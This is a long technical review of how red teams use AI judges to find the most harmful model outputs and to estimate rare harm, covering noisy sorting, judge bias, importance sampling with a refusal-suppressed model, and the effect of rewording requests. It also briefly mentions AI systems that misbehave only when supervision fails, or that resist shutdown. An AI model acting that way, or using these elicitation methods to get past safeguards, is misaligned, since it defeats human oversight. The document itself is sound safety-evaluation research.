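Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs on a ten-point scale, with an error of 0.6 points in each score. The worst output, W, has a true severity of 9, another 49 are at 8.5, and the other 950 are at 6. With a cutoff of 7.5, W has a 99.4% chance of reaching the shortlist, along with about 47 of the outputs at 8.5 and six of those at 6. If the judge is right 70% of the time on every pair, a bracket for these 54 outputs needs about 700 comparisons. Including the 1,000 initial scores, the search takes about 1,700 judgements and finds W at least 95% of the time. A bracket for the full pool would need about 13,400 comparisons.

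All of that saving comes from the scores. In this example, comparing the outputs on the shortlist has no special advantage over scoring them again, because a single score for each output would put W ahead of a near rival 72% of the time. Comparisons are worthwhile in the third step if the judge is more accurate when it compares, or if its scores are so coarse that the outputs on the shortlist tie however often it scores them. If the judges in *PersEvalBench* had compared only the tied pairs, they would have needed to be right on 72% of them to match the accuracy of comparing every pair, which suggests that the accuracy required can be modest.

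The procedure also saves work only if the shortlist is much smaller than the pool. If half the replies to a prompt set are harmful, hundreds of outputs will tie at the top of a five-step scale, and the team will have to compare nearly as many as before.

The greatest danger is that W never reaches the shortlist. Suppose W is a working recipe in dry academic prose, and the judge always scores such writing two points too low. W will then score around 7 and pass the 7.5 cutoff only about 20% of the time. If it doesn't pass, the comparisons in the third step can't recover it. Lowering the cutoff to 6.5 raises W's chance to 80%, but the shortlist grows to about 240 outputs and the bracket to about 3,200 comparisons. To check whether the cutoff is too high, the team can draw some rejected outputs at random and compare them with the lowest-scoring ones on the shortlist. If the rejected outputs win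 often, the cutoff should be lower. But a judge that scores academic prose too low may well underrate it in comparisons too, and then the check won't work.

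## The case for trusted labels: judge errors that repeat

A judge that underrates the harm in dry academic prose will underrate every recipe in the pool written that way, whether it compares outputs or scores them. The case for trusted labels is that these recurring errors do the most damage to a search, because repeating the judgments can't remove them, and that correcting them requires information from outside the judge. That information usually comes from an audit, a costly assessment, normally by human experts, that the team treats as the truth.

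### A judge with an 80% ceiling

Suppose a judge picks the more harmful output 90% of the time on four fifths of all pairs, but only 10% on the other fifth, where something about the outputs misleads it. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. With enough repeated votes, the majority is almost always right on the first group of pairs and almost always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy cannot rise above 80%.

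In a bracket of eight outputs, the worst output, W, has to win three matches. The next table assumes that the misjudged pairs are spread independently over the pool, so each match has a one-in-five chance of being a misjudged pair. The last column shows results for a judge that is also right 74% of the time but makes only independent errors.

| Votes per match | Chance that a match goes right | Chance that W wins | Chance that W wins if errors are independent |
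|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 48% | 58% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 50% | 69% |
| 21 | 80.0% | 51% | 97% |

With 1,024 outputs and ten rounds, W's chance never exceeds 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

The team can't detect the problem from the judge's answers, because two votes on the same pair agree 82% of the time whether the judge is right on that pair 90% or 10% of the time. If the team estimates the error rate from this agreement, it gets 10%, when the true average is 26%. If it then waits until one output leads by three votes, it will calculate odds of 729 to 1 (9³) that the leader is more harmful, but it will be right only 80% of the time. Matches that stop early, like those of Falahatgar and colleagues, end just as quickly on a pair the judge usually gets wrong as on any other.

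The 51% also depends on which pairs are misjudged. Eight outputs form 28 pairs, and a fifth of those is about six. If all six involve W, it can reliably beat only one of its seven rivals and will almost certainly lose. If none do, it will almost certainly win given enough votes. Real biases usually concern a feature of the output, such as style, so errors are likely to cluster on particular outputs.

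Audits can raise W's chance of winning above the ceiling. If experts audit the two finalists, only two of W's matches still depend on the judge, and its chance rises from 51% to 64%. If they audit the four semifinalists, it rises to 80%.

### One noisy answer per pair

In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) study a judge that gives only one answer per pair, so comparisons cannot be repeated. Each answer is right with probability at least one half plus a fixed gap, and errors on different pairs are independent. Perfect sorting is impossible with such a judge, so they look for the order that contradicts the fewest of its answers.

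This works because a large mistake in the order requires many wrong answers at once. Suppose the judge errs on 20% of pairs. There is a 20% chance that it got the pair of W and the runner-up wrong, in which case swapping them fits the answers better. Moving W down to eleventh place fits the answers at least as well as the true order only if the judge got at least five of the ten pairs involved wrong, which has a 3% chance. For 21st place, the chance is 0.3%.

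Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, every output in the best-fitting order is within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position, where n is the size of the pool. The average error is a number of places that doesn't grow with n. The team needs on the order of n·log n comparisons, far fewer than the number of pairs.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. According to *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017), any method will, with a probability above 1/n, put W and the output in place

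h = ln n / (2·ln((1−p)/p))

in the wrong order. For 1,000 outputs and an error rate of p = 0.45, h is 17. Exchanging these two outputs changes the expected answer for only 2h − 3 pairs, and each answer can shift the odds by a factor of at most (1−p)/p, so the evidence is limited however cleverly the team uses it.

The upper bound is much looser. With the constants in Braverman and Mossel's proof, it guarantees only that W is within tens of millions of places of the top, even in a pool of 1,000. The theorem describes how the error grows with the pool, but experts can't use it to decide how many outputs to read. By a rough calculation, if the judge compares all 499,500 pairs once with p = 0.2 and the team ranks the outputs by wins, W will finish about 13th on average. Experts who read the top 50 would find it about 99% of the time.

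Finding the order with the fewest upsets can take a very long time, because the original algorithm's running time is n raised to a power that grows as 1/gap⁴. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm with the same kind of guarantee that runs in time proportional to n·log n, as fast as ordinary sorting. In their 2025 paper, Geissmann and colleagues prove this for error rates below one quarter.

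All these guarantees hold only if the judge's errors on W's pairs are mostly unrelated to each other. If the judge underrates W's style, it will get many of those pairs wrong, and W may end up far outside the top 50.

### Outputs too close for the judge to tell apart

A judge may also repeat its mistakes because it can't perceive small differences. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) takes this idea from experimental psychology, where a "just noticeable difference" is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. Its judge is always right when two severities differ by more than a threshold Δ, but can give either answer when they are closer. Since the judge might give the same wrong answer every time, the paper's methods never ask about a pair twice.

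If the judge compares every pair, the output with the most wins is within 2Δ of the worst output's severity. Suppose the worst output, W, has a severity of 9 and Δ is 1.5. An output with a severity below 6 can beat only outputs below 7.5, because the judge is right whenever two severities differ by more than Δ. W beats all of those outputs, including the one below 6, so it has more wins.

No deterministic method can guarantee a better result. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the judge's answers give no basis for choosing among the three. Their severities could be 6, 7.5 and 9, and the method might return the output with severity 6.

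Comparing every pair of 1,000 outputs takes 499,500 comparisons. Ajtai and colleagues give a method that needs about 63,000. Each round compares 32 outputs (about √n) with each other, compares the winner with the rest of the pool, and drops every output that loses to it. If a round removes W, that round's winner must be within Δ of W, and any output that survives the round must be within Δ of that winner.

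Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues (2016), in *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators*, make the harsher assumption that an adversary chooses the answers on close pairs in order to mislead the search. If the adversary must fix its answers in advance, a very simple method works:

1. Pick a random output as the pivot.
2. Compare every other output with it.
3. Keep only the outputs that beat the pivot, and repeat until one is left. If none beat it, return the pivot.

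The method always returns an output within 2Δ of the most harmful one, and it takes fewer than 2n comparisons on average, or under 2,000 for a pool of 1,000. The analysis assumes that the judge's answers don't depend on earlier questions, which is true of a judge that always makes the same mistakes. The count is this low because the analysis also assumes that the judge never errs on clearly different outputs, which is optimistic for a real judge.

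An adversary that adapts to earlier questions can make the pivot lose every comparison, so that each round removes only one output. Acharya and colleagues also have a method for this case. It takes on the order of n·ln(1/δ) comparisons for a failure probability of δ, but the constant in their proof is 177. For 1,000 outputs and δ = 0.05, the bound is over half a million comparisons, more than it takes to compare every pair once.

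They also prove that 2Δ is the limit for randomized methods. On some pools, any method that tries to get closer than 2Δ fails almost half the time, and getting closer than Δ is no easier than guessing W at random. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) extends the randomized approach to sorting a whole pool, using on the order of n·log²n comparisons.

Errors of this kind can accumulate in the searches that red teams use. In a search like Rainbow Teaming's, which keeps only the latest winner, W can lose to a slightly milder output, which then loses to one milder still. Acharya and colleagues construct pools in which this search almost always ends about log n/log log n thresholds below W once the pool is very large. An ordinary bracket can lose up to Δ per round. In their simulations, where W had a severity of 4Δ and the other outputs ranged from 0 to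 3Δ, the bracket sometimes returned an output with a severity of 0. To limit the loss, they save a random sample of outputs from each round and compare all the saved outputs with each other at the end, which usually gets within 3Δ of W.

These methods work without a value for Δ, but the team needs one to know how far the result might be from the worst output. If the judge can overlook a difference of five points on a ten-point scale, Δ is 5, and an output within 2Δ of the worst might be a refusal. A judge that underrates academic prose by up to two points and is otherwise exact has a Δ of 2. The team can't learn Δ from the judge's comparisons, so it needs some outputs whose severity experts have already established.

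### When the judge prefers a style

Some wrong answers conflict with the rest of the data, and a team can repair those without experts. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) ranks responses when an attacker has altered some of the comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, one severity per output determines all the win rates, so a few altered win rates stand out from the pattern. The paper's guarantee requires fewer than n/(512·μ²·r) altered comparisons for each output, where n is the number of outputs in the pool. For the Bradley–Terry model r is 2, and μ, which measures how unevenly the pattern is spread over the outputs, is at least 1. This allows at most two altered comparisons per output in a pool of 3,000 and none in a pool of 1,000. The method did well under severe corruption in the paper's experiments, but the proof covers very little of that corruption.

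A judge's preference for a certain style is harder to detect because it affects every comparison of an output in the same way. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two answers in 100% of pairs with the same content. Length alone does not explain this, because the model penalized obvious filler. Their experiments concern the quality of answers, but the same mathematics applies to the severity of harm.

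They extend the Bradley–Terry model with two kinds of bias. If s is an output's severity, and x is 1 if it has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, the log-odds that the judge picks output a, shown first, over output b are

(s_a − s_b) + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ.

Here c is the strength of the judge's preference for the feature, and κ is its preference for whichever output comes first.

Suppose W is a working poison recipe in plain prose, with a severity of 5, and X is a fake recipe in alarming language, with a severity of 4. The judge's preference for alarming language adds c = 2 to X's apparent severity, raising it to 6. Ignoring any effect of position, the judge picks X over W 73% of the time. But a judge with no such preference would do the same if X really had a severity of 6. We could estimate the 73% very precisely from a million comparisons and still not know whether the judge prefers alarming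 language or X is really more severe.

Comparing W and X with other outputs doesn't help either. If the team raises the severity of every alarming output by 2 and lowers c by 2, every probability in the model stays the same. The comparisons determine only the apparent severity, s + c·x. Xu and colleagues point out that psychometricians have long known about this problem, but that people who work on AI judges report "debiased" scores as if they had measured the bias from the data.

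They also checked the result on 48 sets of comparisons from real judges. They fixed c at several values, refitted everything else, and measured how much worse the model fitted the data. The difference was 0.0000 nats (units of log-likelihood) in every set, including the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Software still returns a value for c, because the usual fitting method assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. Correcting for the feature helps when this is roughly true and otherwise makes the results worse. In simulations, the correction began to hurt once the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a value between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, human raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the share of the best summaries that the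 method found from 52% to 43%.

Red teams should therefore be careful about correcting for length. Complete instructions for a crime are usually longer and more harmful than vague hints, so the correction could push the worst outputs down the ranking.

### Trusted anchors and paired renderings

Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. The first uses a small set of pairs with trusted labels, called anchors, to decide whether to correct for a feature. They fit the model with and without the correction, and keep the correction only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

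The rule was tested on 60 pools with five judges, drawing the anchors 100 times for each pool. With five anchors, it wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more, it never did, though 60 pools are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6% per pool. The rule is cautious, so it also misses many useful corrections. When elaboration was unrelated to quality, the rule turned the correction on in only 59% of trials with 40 anchors. The method found an average of 76% of the best answers in these trials, compared with 85% with the correction always on and about 61% without it.

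Anchors can come from experts or from a stronger judge. A stronger judge is cheaper than experts, but its labels are useful only if it doesn't share the first judge's preference.

The second remedy, paired rendering, presents the same content in two styles. A red team could write several recipes in both dry prose and alarming language, without changing the instructions, and have the judge compare the two versions of each recipe in both orders. The two versions are equally severe, so severity cancels out of the formula, leaving only c and κ. If the judge picks the alarming version 88% of the time after the team corrects for position, c is 2. The team can then subtract 2 from X's apparent severity of 6, which leaves 4, so W ranks as the worst output.

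More data helps when the design uses paired renderings. The evidence about c rose from 10.8 nats with eight pieces of content to 172.7 nats with 40, while the ordinary design gave none at any size.

The method doesn't remove the need for trust, because someone has to confirm that rewriting leaves the severity unchanged. A list of facts about the Moon is equally correct with or without elaborate phrasing, but rewriting a muddled recipe may make it easier to follow and therefore more harmful. An expert should read at least some of the pairs. Both remedies also apply only to features the team has thought of. Anchors may reveal that the judge is often wrong without showing why.

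### Fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues also tested how strongly elaboration misled 15 AI judges. Each pool contained 30 short answers about the Moon, made of true and false statements, and exactly five answers were fully correct. Half the answers had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. The next table shows the share of the five fully correct answers that each judge's comparisons identified.

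| Judge | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 12% | 8% |

The correction works well here partly because it assumes that elaboration is unrelated to quality, and the experiment made that true. The gains were statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, which judged ten pools each. The other three judges with large gains judged too few pools for the test to reach significance.

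The seven perfect results suggest that a team can sometimes avoid a persistent error by paying for a better judge. But two of the seven results each cover only one pool, and checking simple facts about the Moon is easy for a strong model. Judging whether a poison recipe would work is much harder, so the same models may well have persistent errors there.

### Varying the prompt, the order and the judge

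Repeating a comparison can still reduce persistent errors if each repeat changes something that causes them. The clearest example is swapping the order of the two outputs, as Rainbow Teaming does. Xu and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-chat would choose the second of two equally good answers about 92% of the time. Asking in both orders cancels that preference and lets the team measure it.

In the Moon experiment, a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as counting wins. This is a slightly unfair test of swapping the order, since the data already contained both orders and had little position bias left to remove. Still, the result shows that swapping does not reduce the judge's preference for elaboration.

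Different prompts may help in the same way when a mistake depends on the wording of the question. For example, a judge that reacts to alarming language might do better if asked only whether the instructions would work. Some errors also look persistent only because the judge gives the same answer each time to a close question. Xu and colleagues found that one open model was uncertain about 43% of pairs, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Recording only the more probable answer turns that uncertainty into a repeated error. Sampling fresh answers and averaging them recovers the judge's actual leaning, though that leaning may be wrong.

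Using several judges can help more. Suppose each judge reliably misjudges a fifth of all pairs, as in the 80% example, but different judges misjudge different pairs independently. With enough votes from each judge, a majority of three judges finds W in the eight-output bracket 72% of the time, and a majority of nine finds it 94% of the time. But if half of the misjudged pairs are the same for every judge, then every judge gets the same tenth of all pairs wrong. W then wins each match at most 90% of the time, so its chance of winning all three matches is at most 0.9³, or 73%, however many judges vote.

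The Moon experiment suggests that many judges share some preferences. Thirteen of the 15 judges favoured elaborate answers, though several only slightly. Xu and colleagues also report that fitting a single bias to the combined verdicts of two judges made the results worse, because the judges had different biases. A team that uses a panel should therefore estimate each judge's bias separately.

Changing the prompt or adding judges can't correct a mistake that every judge makes under every prompt. If no model on the panel can detect that a poison recipe is missing a step it needs to work, they may all rank it above a working recipe, whatever the prompt and whichever recipe comes first. A chemist who knows the step could correct that ranking with a single label.

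## The case for estimating rare harm instead of finding the worst output

A chemist who reads the ten worst outputs in a pool can tell whether any of the poison recipes would work, but not whether the model will later write a more effective one. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure a tail probability, the chance that a randomly drawn output reaches some rare, high level of severity, such as complete instructions for making a poison.

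### Outputs that never enter the pool

Suppose a model writes a working poison recipe once in 100,000 outputs. The chance that N independent outputs contain no recipe is (1 − 1/100,000)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 300,000 (100,000 × ln 20). A team that samples only 3,000 outputs has at most a 3% chance of finding a recipe, however good its judge is. But a service that handles a million similar queries a day would produce about ten recipes daily.

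If 300,000 outputs contain no recipe, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. To measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate, the team would need about 100 recipes, and therefore about ten million outputs. Researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare harm from much smaller samples.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A query can be risky even if it has never yet produced a harmful output. Jones and colleagues use this to forecast harm in a large deployment from a small evaluation:

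1. Take a set of evaluation queries from the same source as the queries expected in use. For each, measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a random reply shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
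4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods higher than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives a straight line in step 3. They don't prove this, but they support it with the quality of the forecasts and an analogy to how language models improve with training.

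If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst-query risk by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁹ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for 100,000. The evaluation itself would probably have contained no harmful outputs.

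Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the tests, the harmful output was one fixed sentence containing a key fact about the substance. The probabilities the model assigns to each word give the chance of that sentence directly, so these tests need neither sampling nor a judge. However, they don't count outputs that state the same fact in different words.

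The next table compares the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors are average distances in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (47×) | 2.4 (235×) |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 (6×) | 3.7 (4,500×) |
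| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 (19×) | 2.5 (330×) |

An average error of 47× is large, but 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method underestimated this risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The third row is needed because harm can be likely even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

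A more realistic test sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in use would be no riskier than the worst one in the evaluation gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. But the forecasts went no further than 10,000 queries, and the risks were large enough to measure with a few hundred replies, which probably made forecasting easier. Replies that contained the keyword also might not have given instructions that work.

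The method relies on ten data points, so a different evaluation set can change the forecast a lot. It tends to overestimate, and more so the further ahead it forecasts. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often a model would choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, across sets of ten multiple-choice questions, the baseline did about as well. They also used the forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write a red team's queries. These decisions were correct in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed in risk by more than a factor of 100.

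No test extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and the method gives no margin of error for its forecasts.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

If "harmful" means anything a judge would flag, the first step of the forecast may require thousands of replies to a query before one is harmful. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They draw replies from a model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

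To make that unsafe model, they compare the internal activations of the model under test on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction linked to refusing. Removing part of this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less, without any retraining. Each reply x drawn from the unsafe version then gets the weight

P(x from the original model) / P(x from the unsafe version).

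The estimate is the total weight of the replies that the judge flags, divided by the number of replies drawn.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some query once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version does so half the time. If the unsafe version makes all harmful replies more likely by the same factor, each harmful reply has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 draws from the unsafe version are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

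The unsafe version must also resemble the original. If it refuses too rarely, it mostly writes replies the original would almost never write, and the estimate may depend on a few replies with very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or have the unsafe version write only the beginning of a reply and the original write the rest. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the queries.

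On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 weighted replies gave mostly the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and the reduction was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

These tests provide little evidence about much smaller probabilities. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary replies used as a reference contain only one harmful reply on average, and the comparison left out queries with no harmful replies in that reference sample. The method estimates that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, has a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of answering one request harmfully, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero, yet a slightly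 different wording got a harmful reply 14% of the time. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

#### The effect of harmless rewording

Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without any tricks to get around the model's safety training. The first two columns of figures in the next table give the estimated chance of a harmful reply to a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes. The last two give the share of 100 requests for which at least one of 100 ordinary replies was harmful.

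| Model | One request, original | One request, worst rewording | 100 requests, original | 100 requests, worst rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% | 17% | 64% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording. The last two columns are better evidence because they come from ordinary sampling, and they still show a large effect. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when thousands of users make the same request in different words.

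Estimates for many wordings are more useful. If a share F of all queries has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the highest risk among the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests presumably had versions in both parts, and predicting the risk of new requests would be a harder test.

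### Harm too rare to find

Some failures may be so rare or well hidden that no search finds an example. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) argue that it may still be possible to estimate how likely they are. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular number, but treating the hash as random gives that number a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

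"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studies low probability estimation, the general problem of estimating how likely a model's output is to have some property when its inputs come from a precisely defined distribution, even if that chance is too small to measure by sampling. The paper's experiments are much simpler than red teaming. The models have one, two or four layers, while large models have dozens. The inputs are random strings of text fragments called tokens, drawn from eight distributions, and the rare event is that the model chooses one particular token next. The true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, were measured by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

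Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the model output the token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD then counts how many of those would output the token, so it doesn't need to find an actual input that does.

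Importance sampling did better than QLD, and all the methods did better than ordinary sampling. However, many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a team studying a real rare failure wouldn't know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with a scoring formula that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD gave estimates that were too high. The paper also introduces a method that works in stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six stages, the estimate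 is one in a million. This method was usually more accurate than QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but QLD did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A team that worries mainly about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists low probability estimation as an open problem in its research agenda. According to AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, an AI system trying to escape human control might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision would fail. An ordinary test with a few thousand queries would miss these cases, and a search might too if the system could recognize the test. AISI asks for better methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and for ways to construct the situations in which a model would misbehave. Existing methods are far from this goal because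 they estimate the chance of a single token in a small model, whereas real harm usually takes a long reply or a series of actions.

### Why teams still search for the worst output

A developer who learns that one reply in 100,000 is a working poison recipe knows how big the problem is, but not how to fix it. With the recipe and the query that produced it, an expert can check whether the recipe works, and the developer can look for the weakness that caused it and train the model to correct that weakness. A concrete output may also persuade a manager who doubts a forecast.

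Searching also doesn't require the assumption that future queries will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues draw their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. A forecast based on a thousand plain questions doesn't account for a role-play trick that someone invents next month. Even ordinary users could break the assumption, since harmless rewording alone can raise the risk from one in a million to 19%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the fit of the curve, by fine-tuning a model so that extreme-value forecasts of its risk become more accurate.

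Jones and colleagues reply that searching can find failures too rare ever to happen in use and can miss common ones by attacking in the wrong place. This seems right, but it supports using both search and estimation. Estimation gives the probability needed for a release decision that depends on how often harm will occur, but a developer who wants to remove the harm also needs examples.

Importance sampling can supply both a probability estimate and examples of harmful output. In the earlier example, the 500 draws from the unsafe version include about 250 harmful replies. A team can search these for the worst by pairwise comparison, and use the replies' weights to see which ones the original model could plausibly write. Conversely, Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate a probability if the team can calculate the weights.

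The same kind of sampling can help remove harm. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to write outputs that the first model's reward system scores badly, then train the first model to make those outputs less likely. In a small experiment with two-token outputs, standard training quickly made swear words rarer but then almost stopped improving, because the model no longer wrote enough of them to learn from. The new method kept making them rarer, with almost no loss in average reward.

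### When false alarms outnumber real harm

Most estimates of rare harm depend on a judge to decide which outputs are harmful. Suppose again that one output in 100,000 is a working recipe. The judge catches 90% of the recipes and wrongly flags only one harmless output in 1,000. In a million outputs, it flags nine of the ten recipes and about 1,000 harmless outputs. The measured rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high, and fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are recipes.

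A team could subtract the expected number of false alarms, but a 1% relative error in the judge's assumed false positive rate would change the result by ten outputs, which is as many as there are recipes. Keeping false alarms to a tenth of the real cases would require a false positive rate of about one in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, the judge would have to assess three million harmless outputs without a false alarm, and someone would have to check that they were all harmless.

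Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs, not how often they are harmful. It can even make the problem harder to notice, because a team that runs it once may see no false alarms. In the example with 500 draws, about 250 are refusals, each with a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 at random, 78% of runs contain no false alarm and give estimates close to the correct 1 in 10,000. In the other 22%, each false alarm adds about 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate.

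Jones and colleagues avoid false alarms of this kind by using a fixed sentence, but this ignores every other way to give the same information. For testing a wide range of inputs, Wu and Hilton suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could never meet the definition by accident. For a poison recipe, someone still has to decide whether an output meets the definition.

Pairwise comparison can help with that decision. Experts may not have time to read all 1,009 flagged outputs, but repeated comparisons can move the nine recipes close to the top of the list if the judge's errors are independent.

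## How often judges of harm are wrong, and how a search collects their mistakes

Researchers have checked real judges of harm against human labels, and the results range from 93% agreement to no better than a coin flip. Much of the difference comes from which outputs the judges assessed.

### Judges against people

Few studies have judges rank outputs by harm. Atil and colleagues did this with 984 prompts, each answered by three small models from 2023. Pairs of students ranked the three replies from least to most harmful, or marked them as harmless. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, ranked the same replies, and two experts ranked the replies to 85 of the prompts.

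The study compares rankings by rank-biased overlap, which measures how many items two lists share as one reads down from the top. Identical lists score 1. On the 85 prompts, the experts' rankings scored 0.66 with the students', 0.57 with Claude's, 0.50 with GPT-4o's and 0.44 with Llama's. The models' rankings overlapped more with each other, scoring between 0.68 and 0.78.

These scores measure how much two rankings overlap, not how accurate they are. Two random orders of three outputs would have an average overlap of about 0.67 if every output had a rank and every depth counted equally, so the differences between the scores are more informative. The models agreed with each other more than with the experts, as one would expect if they share some mistakes. They also called fewer outputs harmful than people did. For a prompt about how to rob someone, Llama gave its highest harm rating to an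 output that only described the setting of a robbery, not to one that explained how to approach the victim.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models from 2023 and 2024 choose the safer of two replies, or call a tie, on 2,303 pairs. Three people had judged each pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs overall. Every model agreed on fewer than 60% of the self-harm pairs, while the best model reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

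If the human majority was always right, these models had an error rate p of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. If their errors were independent, repeating each question could make up for that. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the questions with the models' randomness switched off, GPT-4 Turbo changed only 5.7% of its votes, and eight of the 11 models changed 1.6% or fewer. So nearly all the disagreement with people would have remained after a second vote of this kind. Sampling with the randomness on might have shown that the models were unsure about some of those pairs.

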